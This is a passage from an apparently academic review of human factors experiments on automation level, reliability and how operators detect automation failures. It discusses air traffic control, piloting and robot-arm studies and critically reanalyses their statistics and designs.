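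Aids with equal percentage reliability may not be equally useful. Someone who always obeyed the stop-or-pass aid would reach a d′ of about 2.56 at 90% reliability and 0.51 at 60%, if the aid erred equally often on bags with and without knives. At 60%, a yes-or-no aid is barely better than chance, while an aid that points to one of several places in a bag gives much more information when it is right equally often. Matching r by percentage may therefore have favored the location aid, although it too lost its benefit at 60%.

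*Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) tested the widest range of degrees and reliabilities. Forty-five participants worked on four simultaneous tasks based on a NASA simulation of cockpit work: monitoring gauges, answering radio calls, managing fuel-like resources and keeping a moving cursor on target. Each person spent six minutes at each of five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automated. The study randomly assigned people to automation that was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable. Only the automation of the cursor task failed, and an on-screen indicator showed when it did.

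Tracking improved with both automation level and reliability. Both factors had a clear effect in the overall test, which combined tracking, situation awareness and heart-rate measures, and there was no sign of an interaction (p = .905). Taken at face value, these results mean that automation level still mattered when reliability varied independently, and about equally at 50% and 99% reliability.

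That is weaker support for the lumberjack effect than it looks. The performance measure was the cursor's average distance from its target over a whole scenario, including the time when the machine was steering, so most of the benefit could have come from good machine steering. The researchers did not report separately how well people steered after the automation stopped. The experiment also did not test whether people noticed failures, because the indicator signaled each one.

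There is also a statistical reason to doubt that the interaction is absent. The published test of automation level on tracking has 195 error degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations behind it, but only 45 people took part. This suggests that the analysis treated each person's five scenarios as coming from five different people. Treating the data this way exaggerates the evidence for an effect of reliability, which varied between people. It also leaves ordinary differences between people as noise in the comparison of automation levels, which could hide an interaction.

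Situation awareness scores rose steeply with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack account predicts. But the scores came from a questionnaire that adds a person's rated understanding to the attention they have available and subtracts the demands on their attention. Automation that makes the job easier raises this score even if the operator knows nothing more about the task, so the finding is better evidence of lower workload than of better awareness.

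*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) varied automation level and reliability in separate experiments. Participants played a gambling task in which each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts and the money is lost. One experiment varied the machine's share in the decision to start inflating the balloon, and participants took fewer risks with more automation. Another varied the reliability of an advisory aid, and participants took more risks when the aid was more reliable. This design can't show whether the effect of automation level would be the same at a different reliability.

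### When the spacecraft fails and the automation doesn't

Operators also watch for faults in the system the automation controls. Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, put ten qualified pilots in a NASA motion simulator for the last stage of a Moon landing. The autopilot flew half of the 32 test trials, and the pilot controlled pitch, roll and descent by hand on the other half. A thruster or the radar failed on 25% of trials for five of the pilots and on 75% for the other five. The pilots had to notice each failure and identify whether it was in a thruster or the radar.

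Marquez and Ramirez varied how often the spacecraft failed, and so how often there was something to detect. They kept the automation's reliability, r, fixed at 100%, so their experiment does not test the effect of reliability, though it is easy to mistake for one that does.

| Average rates | Failures on 25% of trials | Failures on 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, autopilot flying | 83% | 93% |
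| Hits, pilot flying | 78% | 92% |
| False alarms, autopilot flying | 12% | 13% |
| False alarms, pilot flying | 26% | 15% |

Pilots did slightly better with more automation in every row and column. The d′ calculated from these averages is about 2.1 with the autopilot and 1.4 by hand when failures were rare, and about 2.6 and 2.4 when they were common. In the published tests, neither the effect of automation (p = .24) nor its interaction with failure frequency (p = .47) was significant, but more frequent failures did improve sensitivity (p = .048).

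Marquez and Ramirez expected the autopilot to help, because a pilot who isn't flying has attention to spare for the instruments. The averages are in that direction, but there are too few data to confirm it. Each pilot in the 25% group had only eight failures to detect, about four under each kind of control, so missing one changed the hit rate by about 25 points. False alarm rates in the 75% group have the same problem, because only eight trials had no failure.

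The experiment is mild evidence against the idea that taking people off the controls always makes them worse at noticing trouble. It didn't test recovery from a faulty autopilot, since the autopilot never failed. The trials were also short, at 80 seconds with the autopilot and 95 by hand, and the pilots knew their job was to look for failures. Someone watching an autopilot for hours, with no particular reason to expect a problem, might do much worse.

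### Expected and experienced reliability

Operators cannot see an aid's actual reliability (r), so they estimate how often it will fail from what the researchers told them and what they have seen so far. How closely they watch the aid depends on that estimate. Crossing degree of automation with actual reliability usually changes both the number of failures and the operators' expectations, so any effect of reliability may come from either.

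Researchers can separate expected reliability from actual reliability by changing only the instructions. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) told participants in a simulated air traffic control task how reliable to expect the automation to be. The automation then missed a single conflict. Participants detected the miss better when they expected low reliability at that moment than when they expected high reliability. None of them had seen the automation fail before, so the difference came from expectation. Trust also grew the longer participants used the automation before it failed, so a late failure may be harder to catch than an early one even when the instructions stay the same.

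The experiments that varied failure rates gave participants similar starting expectations in different ways. Marquez and Ramirez trained every pilot with failures on half the trials, so both groups began the test with the same expectation and then had to adjust it in opposite directions. In the 2025 cockpit study, participants were told that the automation was imperfect but not which reliability group they were in. The scenarios in that study lasted only six minutes each, however, and participants in the 50% group may have spent part of their session learning how unreliable their automation was.

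People may also expect different things from aids with different degrees of automation. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, trust was higher in the resolving aid, which suggests that its users expected more of it. Some of their delay in resolving the conflicts it missed could come from misplaced confidence in the aid rather than from how much of the job it did. The researchers could test this by telling both groups that their aid will miss one conflict in five.

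Telling operators the reliability figure would not keep their expectations equal for long if one aid's failures are easier to overlook. If more automation makes misses harder to notice, operators of the more automated aid will experience it as more reliable, watch it less closely and overlook still more misses. That difference in experienced reliability would be a mediator rather than a confound. This loop had limited scope in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, because the two groups eventually resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts.

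## Do lower and higher automation fail in the same way?

Two aids can both be 80% reliable and still fail in ways that place very different demands on the operator. A reliability percentage measures how often an aid fails, but not what it gets wrong, which part of it breaks, whether anything on the screen reveals the failure, or whether the operator has seen one before. Two air traffic experiments from the University of Western Australia, both published in 2025, show how much these differences can matter. People recovered faster with the less automated aid in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, but in the other experiment they were far more likely to miss the less automated aid's failure altogether.

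### What the aid gets wrong

An aid can leave out advice or give bad advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared these two errors the first time an aid failed after working correctly. They link missing advice to complacency, where people stop watching the automation closely, and incorrect advice to automation bias, where people follow the machine over other evidence. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, attributes both overlooked problems and wrongly followed advice to automation bias.

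Some failures are possible only at a higher degree of automation. For example, an aid that resolves conflicts can send an aircraft into the path of another, which an aid that only highlights conflicts can't do. Wickens describes tests of a resolution aid with 48 people who had air traffic experience. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have caused a second conflict, and performance dropped sharply. As Wickens acknowledges, the tests didn't include a failure of a less automated aid, so they can't show whether the higher degree of automation made the drop worse.

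Researchers who want to match failures therefore have to choose a kind that can occur in both aids, such as a missed conflict. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the failures that are probably most worrying in an aid that acts.

Matching the cause of a failure may not match its consequences either. In the robot-arm experiment mentioned earlier, everyone received the same wrong coordinates on the seventh trial, after six trials without a failure. The autopilot would drive the arm into the table if its users did nothing, whereas people with only a guidance line had to steer it there themselves. This difference comes from the automation, so it belongs in the total effect of more automation. But it also means extra collisions with the autopilot don't prove that its users understood the situation less well.

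Manzey and colleagues found signs of an effect of the degree of automation when they removed the aid, but none when it gave a wrong diagnosis. The students could hardly miss the aid's removal, and an alarm still announced each fault in the life-support system, so removing the aid mainly tested whether they could still do the work. The wrong diagnosis tested whether they would notice an error. Students who noticed it spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, even when they opened the right readings.

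### Visibility, and the first failure

Missed conflicts in air traffic experiments are usually silent failures, meaning that no message announces them. Silent failures can differ in how much time they leave the user to respond. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies failures of self-steering cars by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Two aids with the same reliability figure could leave their users very different amounts of time to respond.

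The same driving study needed several repetitions of each failure to estimate responses well, but it warns that people may become highly practised at handling a few specific failures. Presenting only one failure per person would avoid this practice effect but give little data.

Wickens argues that the first failure is the worst because operators don't expect it, and that the lumberjack effect should be strongest then. After a failure, people probably watch more closely for a while. *How Can I Trust You?*, another driving study, starts from the hypothesis that monitoring jumps when automation fails and then declines slowly as it works again. If that is right, an average over several failures combines the responses of people who suspect nothing with those of people who have recently seen the automation fail.

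Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the first failure from that of later ones. The 88 engineering students worked with an aid for either half an hour or two hours before it gave a critical wrong diagnosis. For half of the groups, the aid had already made an error at the start. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end. They concluded that an automation failure affects people more strongly than a period of reliable service. However, every student used the most automated aid, so the experiment couldn't test whether the first failure does more damage at a higher degree of automation.

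### Six missed conflicts

Griffiths and colleagues matched the failures of their two aids more carefully than most studies do. Both aids missed the same six of the thirty conflicts, so both were 80% reliable. Neither aid signaled its misses. An indicator on the map showed whether the automation was active, and it did not change when the aid missed a conflict.

| Measure | Result | p | Difference in standard deviations |
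|---|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve missed conflicts | 12.1 seconds longer with the resolving aid | < .01 | 0.46 |
| Share of missed conflicts resolved | No significant difference | .14 | 0.21 |
| False alarms on near-misses | More with the highlighting aid | < .001 | 0.63 |
| Workload | Somewhat higher with the highlighting aid | .08 | 0.25 |
| Engagement | Somewhat higher with the highlighting aid | .05 | 0.28 |

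The differences of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.28 are calculated from the published test statistics. Fatigue did not differ between the groups. Students in both groups accepted aircraft into the sector and handed them off almost perfectly and equally fast. The experiment did not measure routine conflict detection, so it tested only the part of the lumberjack effect that concerns automation failure.

The slower recovery is unlikely to be due to chance, since a 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the same statistics, runs from about 5 to 19 seconds. The accuracy result is less informative than "no difference" suggests, because the data are also consistent with a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. Recovery times cover only the conflicts that students resolved, so a conflict that a student never noticed lowers the accuracy score but is left out of the average recovery time.

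The two aids' misses were identical, but the aids differed in several other ways. Only 24 of the highlighting aid's 42 highlights (57%) marked real conflicts, while the resolving aid acted only on real ones. These figures and the ones that follow are calculated from the experiment's design.

Counting the near-misses changes the reliability figures. There were 48 conflicts and near-misses. The resolving aid handled 42 of them correctly (87.5%), separating 24 conflicts and leaving 18 near-misses alone. If a highlight means "this is a conflict", the highlighting aid was right about only 24 of the 48 (50%). If it means "these two are at the same altitude on converging paths", which is what the researchers told the students, the aid was right about 42 (87.5%). Whether the two aids were equally reliable in the students' experience therefore depends on how the students interpreted the colours.

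The missed conflicts also stood out in different ways under lower and higher automation. The resolving aid ordered a climb as soon as the student accepted the second aircraft of a pair. After it had resolved 24 conflicts, the only pairs still at the same altitude were the 6 conflicts it had missed and the 18 near-misses. None of these pairs was coloured and only a quarter needed action, so students had to work out where each pair was heading to tell the missed conflicts from the near-misses.

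The highlighting aid coloured all of the 48 pairs except the 6 conflicts it missed. These may have been harder to notice because coloured pairs elsewhere drew the eye. But a student who noticed one, and had worked out that uncoloured pairs were always conflicts, could have acted without calculating anything. The published results don't show whether students did this.

Students with the highlighting aid also had to intervene more often. They had to act on 30 of the 48 pairs, compared with 6 of the 24 pairs that the resolving aid left alone. When most pairs need action, it makes sense to intervene on weaker evidence, which is faster and produces more false alarms. The highlighting group was faster and did produce more false alarms.

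Some of the 12.1 seconds could therefore reflect a lower threshold for acting. That part of the difference would still count towards the total effect, because a resolving aid removes real conflicts, but it would be poor evidence that the aid's users had lost awareness of the traffic. Analysing false alarms together with hits on the missed conflicts might separate the two explanations, but the response times alone can't.

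### One missed conflict

A second experiment from the same laboratory varied which component failed. Its 192 participants did the same kind of simulated air traffic task, with a highlighting aid, a resolving aid, or both. The automation failed only once. Among participants with both aids, either only the resolving aid failed or both aids did.

| Aids provided | What failed | Miss rate compared with the resolving aid alone |
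|---|---|---|
| Resolving | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Both | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |

The 42-point gap is the direct comparison between lower and higher degrees of automation, and it runs against the lumberjack effect because more people missed the failure of the less automated aid. The baseline miss rate must be at least 8%, or the group with 8 points fewer misses would have a negative rate. So at least half of the people with only the highlighting aid missed the conflict. If the four groups had 48 people each, 42 points is about twenty people, which is much too large a gap to attribute to chance.

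When both aids were present and only the resolving aid failed, participants detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those with the resolving aid alone. This is not very surprising, because the highlighting aid still worked and coloured the pair that the resolving aid had missed. Misses also fell by 8 percentage points, but that is only about four people in groups of 48, so the gain in speed is more convincing.

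The two groups with both aids had the same degree of automation. They differed only in whether the highlights failed along with the resolving aid, and their miss rates were 23 points apart. Which components fail can therefore greatly affect performance during a failure, even when the degree of automation stays the same.

A comparison with people who had only the resolving aid helps to explain why. When the aids failed, the pair they missed was neither coloured nor separated for either group, yet people with both aids overlooked it more often, by 15 points. Most likely, they had learned to rely on the colours to decide where to look. The researchers also concluded that participants relied too heavily on the highlighting.

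It would be tempting to conclude that designers should add highlights to a resolving aid. That depends on how often the two fail together, which is likely if both use the same software to predict conflicts. Suppose the highlights also fail on a share p of the conflicts that the resolving aid misses. Taking the two differences at face value, adding highlights changes the miss rate by

15p − 8(1 − p) = 23p − 8

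percentage points. This is zero when p is about 0.35. If the highlights fail on more than about a third of the resolving aid's misses, adding them makes matters worse. The estimate is rough, since the 8 and the 15 both come from small groups, and from a single failure per person.

The comparison closest to a matched failure is between people with only the highlighting aid and people with both aids when both aids failed. In each case, an uncoloured conflict stayed on the map and no aid resolved it. Adding the resolving aid lowered the miss rate from 42% to 15%, so more automation went with better detection. But the resolving aid also took over most of the manual work, which would leave more time to search the map. The results of Griffiths and colleagues fit this explanation. In their highlighting group, each one-point rise in a student's workload above that student's own average roughly halved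 the odds of resolving a missed conflict.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments agree less than one would hope for such similar tasks. Griffiths and colleagues found faster recovery with the highlighting aid and no clear difference in misses. The single-failure experiment found many more misses with it. (The 23.6 seconds is not part of the conflict, because it compares two aids with one.)

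Speed and accuracy are separate measures, which explains part of the contradiction. People who watch the colours might either spot an uncoloured conflict quickly or never see it, so their recorded times would be short and their miss rate high. But this can't explain why the miss rates were similar in one experiment and 42 points apart in the other.

Dependence on the highlights can't explain the difference alone either. The highlighting aid did the same job in both experiments, down to colouring the near-misses, so the same component failed in the same way. If people depend on the colours, they should do so in both experiments, so something else must explain why this dependence caused so many misses in only one.

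The number of failures is the most likely explanation for the different results. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, an alert sounded and the aircraft turned yellow whenever two of them came too close. This showed students when they had overlooked the first missed conflict, so they could start checking uncoloured pairs. Participants in the single-failure experiment had no such chance to learn. If the first of the six failures produced a 42-point gap and the other five produced none, the average gap would be 42 ÷ 6 = 7 points, which the accuracy test could easily have missed.

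Wickens expects the lumberjack effect to be strongest at the first failure, but the experiment that measured only a first failure found the reverse. Under this explanation, both sets of results fit only if surprise magnified the effect of a failure in whichever aid people depended on most. Here that was the colours rather than the automatic resolutions, so a higher degree of automation does not necessarily mean greater dependence.

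The number of failures is also confounded with reliability. At 80% reliability, a session with one failure has five conflicts and a session with six failures has thirty, so an experimenter who wants a single failure in a long session has to make the aid more reliable. Participants in the single-failure experiment may have been caught off guard because they had seen no earlier failure, because their aid had an almost perfect record, or both.

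Practice is a weaker explanation. The students tested by Griffiths and colleagues had spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft before the main task, and then half an hour controlling traffic by hand. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) found in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* that people with better manual conflict detection skill intervened faster and more accurately when automation failed, although skill left much of the variation unexplained. So the extra practice could have helped students find uncoloured conflicts. But students with the resolving aid recovered about as well as those in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, who had not done the extra hour. That experiment had no highlighting group, however, so the practice may still have helped where finding conflicts by eye mattered most.

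Regular pauses could also have helped students find conflicts. Griffiths and colleagues stopped the task every three minutes to ask about workload and trust. The aircraft stayed visible while students answered at their own pace, so they could use the extra time to study the map. Both groups had the same pauses, but students looking for an uncoloured pair may have gained more from them.

Griffiths and colleagues could test the main explanation with data they already have. Their analysis combines the six failures, but comparing only the first failure each of the 204 students met would show whether the highlighting group missed many more of these. If it did, the two experiments would largely agree; otherwise, reliability, practice and the pauses would become more plausible explanations. Five of every six failures in their experiment happened to students whose aid had already failed at least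 once, so the 12.1 seconds is weak evidence about what happens the first time an aid fails.

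## Do operators see the same information in every condition?

Operators can catch an aid's mistake only if they can compare its output with other information. In most experiments that information is on the screen, and what the screen shows often changes with the degree of automation. An aid that recommends actions may display its recommendation in place of the raw data or next to them. An aid that acts by itself may give the operator little more than a short notice afterwards.

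The resolving aid that Griffiths and colleagues tested gave modest feedback of this last kind. When it ordered a climb, the aircraft's altitude changed on the map and an entry appeared in an event log on a second monitor. Otherwise both groups had the same list of routes and the same map, which showed each aircraft's altitude, speed and projected position 20 seconds ahead. So missing raw data can't explain why students with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with its misses, although they lacked the coloured pairs.

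### Replacing the data or adding to them

| Change to the display | Lower degree shows | Higher degree shows | Possible causes of worse failure performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice replaces the data | Altitudes and paths | "Climb" | The machine chooses the action, or the operator has no data to check it with |
| Advice joins the data | Altitudes and paths | Altitudes, paths and "climb" | The machine chooses the action |

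Researchers describe both rows as a move to higher automation, but replacing the data changes what the display shows as well as the degree of automation. In the invented example from the first section, replacement lowered failure detection by 20 percentage points and addition lowered it by 8.

Operators who have both the data and the advice may read the data less. The advice causes this change, so it is a mediator and belongs in the total effect of automation. Taking the data off the screen, however, is a separate decision by the experimenter.

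It also matters whether the extra information is raw data or more output from the aid. A diagnosis from the same software is likely to be wrong whenever the recommendation is wrong, so leaving it on the screen may only make the bad advice more convincing.

Crocoll and Coury (1990) included both kinds of comparison in *Status or Recommendation*, an experiment on identifying aircraft in a simulated air defence task. One group saw the aid's identification of each aircraft (the status), another saw a recommended action, and a third saw both. All three groups benefited from correct output, but the status-only group suffered least when it was wrong.

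The group that saw both the status and the recommendations had all the information the status group had, but still did worse when the aid was wrong. Missing information therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the harm from recommendations. But the status also came from the aid, so seeing it probably didn't help this group discover errors.

### Where the ice is, or what to do about it

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested replacement with 27 commercial pilots in three groups of nine. Each pilot flew twenty landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The location of the ice matters because wing stalls and tailplane stalls require nearly opposite recoveries.

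The status display showed pilots where the ice was, while the command display showed them what to do but not where the ice was. A baseline group had neither display. Both displays were right 70% of the time. They helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots performed worse than baseline, and the drop was larger with the command display.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, review the project that this experiment belonged to. The stall rates they give do not separate the two displays: 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At 70% reliability, those rates imply an overall stall rate of

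0.70 × 18.1% + 0.30 × 88.9% = 39%,

which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even, if accurate and inaccurate approaches were otherwise alike.

Missing information could easily explain why performance suffered more with the command display. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls that ice causes, so a pilot who saw "tailplane" could compare that diagnosis with what the aircraft was doing. A pilot who saw only an instruction first had to work out which kind of icing it implied, possibly during a stall.

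Looking out of the window would have been a poor substitute for being told the ice's location, because pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit. Yet in a survey for the same project, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots named visual checks as their main way of detecting ice. A fourth group with both the location and the recommended response would have shown how much of the performance loss with the command display came from hiding the location. The size of that loss is also uncertain, because each group had only nine pilots.

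### Colours that only one group may have had

Sethumadhavan's *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (2009) compared four air traffic aids, one for each stage of automation. According to AviationPros' *Texas Tech psychology student finds less automation better for air traffic controllers*, the 72 participants used aids that colour-coded altitudes, highlighted collision risks, recommended solutions or resolved conflicts automatically. When the automation failed, the group with colour-coded altitudes detected an upcoming collision significantly faster than each of the other groups.

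The drawback therefore appeared once an aid analysed the traffic, well before the stage at which aids choose an action. This is earlier than the boundary proposed in the 2014 meta-analysis, but it fits the previous section's finding that people can come to depend on highlights.

Colour-coded altitudes are also useful information in their own right. Two aircraft in level flight can't collide if they are at different altitudes, so the colours let a controller rule out many pairs at a glance. If the other three groups worked without the colours, they lacked help with the task they had to do by hand when their aid failed.

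Missing colour coding could also have affected the awareness results. Sethumadhavan froze the simulation at random moments and asked participants to recreate each aircraft's location, altitude, heading, destination and call sign from memory. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, Sethumadhavan's dissertation, reports that awareness of altitude and destination statistically accounted for the slower detection with more automation. Colour coding could make altitudes easier to remember, but it should do little for destinations. Its absence from some groups' displays could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. If every group had colour coding, it explains none of the result.

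Sethumadhavan also ran a second scenario with another failure, expecting the first to have made people more careful. The groups with more automation were still slower and had lower awareness. An effect of surprise alone should have worn off by then, but an effect of missing information would persist, because knowing that the aid can fail doesn't give people the information the display leaves out.

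### The same cameras and the same line

The results of the robot-arm experiment discussed earlier are harder to explain by missing information. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people guide a simulated arm to a target with aids that covered progressively later stages. Later-stage automation improved performance and lowered workload while it worked, but caused severe problems when it failed.

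Operators in the simulation watched the arm through three camera views. Wickens notes that when the guidance line led towards the table, a warning about nearby hazards also failed. Operators whose autopilot followed the line apparently had all the visual information available to those who steered along it by hand, but still hit the table more often.

People who steer by hand also get information from their own movements that no camera shows. The autopilot removes that information by taking over the steering, so the loss is part of the effect of automation. However, the displays may not have shown exactly the same content in every condition. Li and colleagues also gave participants an aid that recommended camera views, so what people saw could depend on which recommendations they received and accepted.

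### Changing the display and keeping the aid

A more direct way to measure what information is worth is to give everyone the same aid and vary the display. (The meta-analysis could only compare displays across different experiments, which is probably why it found no effect of them.) The share of the failure cost that better information removes is then

share removed = (failure performance with better information − failure performance without it) / (failure gap between lower and higher automation).

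The top line comes from two groups that used the same highly automated aid, and the gap in the bottom line comes from the original comparison between degrees of automation. In the invented example, showing the raw data removed 12 of the 20 points in that gap, or 60%.

Wickens describes the most encouraging real result. In the previous section's tests of a conflict resolution aid, half of the 48 participants had an extra display that showed traffic from the side, with altitude on the vertical axis. The usual radar map shows altitudes only as numbers.

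Participants with the side view did slightly better while the aid was right, and their performance fell much less when the aid first failed. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. Better information therefore prevented much of the drop in performance at the first failure, without any change in the degree of automation.

This drop in performance is measured against routine performance with the same aid, though, so it is not the gap between lower and higher automation. The experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it supplies the top line of the formula but not the bottom one. Wickens accepts that the full experiment has yet to be done. The test was also close to a best case for the display, because the wrong advice led to a conflict that a side view would make easy to see.

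### Explaining the aid

Other experiments add automation transparency, which shows people what the aid is doing and why. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues covering both normal operation and failures. Transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend on automation more.

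Depending more on the aid helps operators when it is right but is dangerous when it is wrong, so an overall gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how well they perform when the aid fails. In the terms used in the section on reliability, transparency may raise c (the share of correct outputs that lead to a correct action) without raising q (the share of errors that the operator corrects).

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) held the degree of automation fixed. In their task, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Students could always see the vehicles' fuel use, travel time and risk of discovery, along with symbols for factors that might affect these values.

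For half of the missions, the display showed only how the aid weighted these factors. For the other half, it also showed which conditions the aid had considered and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. The fuller display helped operators use the advice more accurately and decide faster, and it lowered their workload. Since the raw data were present throughout, the benefit came from seeing more of the aid's reasoning.

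Tatasciore and colleagues note that in two of their earlier studies, transparency helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. They also cite a study in which Bhaskara and colleagues found that transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. So the evidence that transparency raises c is stronger than the evidence that it raises q, and only q is relevant to the failure half of the lumberjack effect.

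A confidence estimate is a simpler addition, but it has helped little in recent experiments. In the 2024 study, half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. This had no overall effect. When the stated confidence was lower, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, which suggests that they became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

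Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence estimates, in a task where students steered a ship to avoid collisions. Explaining beforehand which factors the aid considered did seem to help. In an earlier study with a similar aid, people followed the advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. People given the explanation followed the advice more often and kept ships further apart. But the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the rules for passing other ships, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

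None of these transparency experiments included a failure of a less automated aid for comparison, so they don't provide a general estimate of how much of the lumberjack effect is due to missing information. The experiment with the side view suggests that the share could be large when the display makes a particular error obvious, but the uneven results with wrong advice suggest that it could also be close to zero.

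### Information that people don't use

Operators may not use information just because it is on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants learned the aid's reliability before each block of missions. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. The researchers suspected that participants hadn't examined the extra information closely enough when they expected the aid to be right.

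If that holds generally, transparency should help least with a rare error by a trusted aid, which is where the lumberjack effect should be strongest. Yet the side view helped in that situation. A likely reason is that it showed the consequence of the advice as a picture, whereas the vehicle display gave reasons that people had to read and check. But the participants with the side view had air traffic experience, unlike the students in the vehicle task, so the difference may not be due to the displays.

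Wickens offers a model of where operators look. It predicts more looking at a display that stands out, that often has something new to show and that matters for the task, and less at one that takes effort to reach:

looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

In the robot-arm task, the model predicted how late operators would look at the display that revealed the wrong path. Across the three conditions (manual control, guidance line and autopilot), its predictions correlated at 0.97 with how often operators entered the danger zone. But this is weak evidence, since with only three conditions a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in six. Operators also did worse than the model predicted, which Wickens takes to mean that some were looking without paying attention.

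Records of what people inspected are better evidence than a prediction. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the students misled by a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so a fuller display might not have helped them.

Researchers can also see what people check by making some information optional. For example, a conflict detection aid could include a tool that measures the range and bearing between two aircraft on request. Everyone would have the same degree of automation and the same available information, and the software could log who used the tool before a failure. However, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which let people choose how much explanation they saw from an 80% reliable aid, did not replicate the benefits of fixed transparency found in earlier studies by the same team. The researchers suggest that including the optional condition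 may have changed how people used the fixed displays.

Extra information can even make operators less aware of the situation. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do several cockpit-like tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of the work. Each aviator used one display that explained the automation's state and reasons and one that did not. Eye tracking showed that the explanations changed how the aviators scanned the screen. With the explanations, they understood the current situation less well and were worse at anticipating what would happen next (p = .005).

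The explanations also increased workload (p = .002), presumably because the aviators had to read them on top of their other tasks. An experimenter who adds explanations to one condition to equalize the information may therefore create a difference in workload. Vogl and colleagues measured workload, awareness and trust, but not recovery from an automation failure, so the net effect on recovery is unknown.

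## Do operators face the same task demands in every condition?

Besides reading explanations, operators who use an aid may have to check that the machine is performing its part of the task, choose among the options it proposes, or prepare instructions for it in advance. Automation also removes work, and operators may spend the time saved on something else. Conditions that differ in the degree of automation therefore often also differ in the operator's other tasks.

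### Work removed and work added

Any work that automation removes counts toward its total effect, but it is harder to classify added work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator needs 4 seconds to think of a plan and 3 seconds to read one that the machine suggests. As the machine does more within the same stage, the operator's time first rises from 4 seconds to at least 7, because the operator has to do both, and then falls to 3 when the operator only has to accept the machine's plan.

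The extra seconds are a confound if the researchers could have built the same degree of automation without them. Operators who choose from a machine's list have to read it, but the researchers could let them skip their own planning whenever the list contains a good option. The intermediate condition would then often take little more than 3 seconds. A finding that intermediate automation raises workload may apply only to the version in which operators must both read the list and make their own plan.

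### Ten ways to share a job

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared ten levels of automation in a simple computer task. Boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and 30 students earned rewards for eliminating them and were penalised for those that got through. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

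| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
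| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The last two levels differ in who monitors the display. The person and the computer share the job at level 9, and the computer does it alone at level 10.

A higher number in this list does not always mean a higher degree of automation. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over the selection, but the student again does part of the option generation. The steps from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7 also return some work to the student. According to the 2014 meta-analysis, none of the experiments it included involved this kind of trade-off between stages and levels, but three of the nine steps in this experiment do.

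In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made their own plans and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options jointly, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that this role may have overloaded the students. According to Endsley and Kaber, generating options jointly was worse than leaving the job to either the person or the computer, as in the invented example.

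The best level of automation depends on how performance is measured. The fewest boxes got through at levels 7 and 8, so someone who counted only missed boxes would recommend a fairly high level, while someone who counted only eliminated boxes would recommend a low one.

To test recovery, the researchers returned the task to manual control three times in a ten-minute trial, for one minute each. Students who had been working at level 3 or level 8 took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes. These levels are far apart on the list, but both required students to queue boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think planning ahead distracted students from what was happening at that moment, including the failure.

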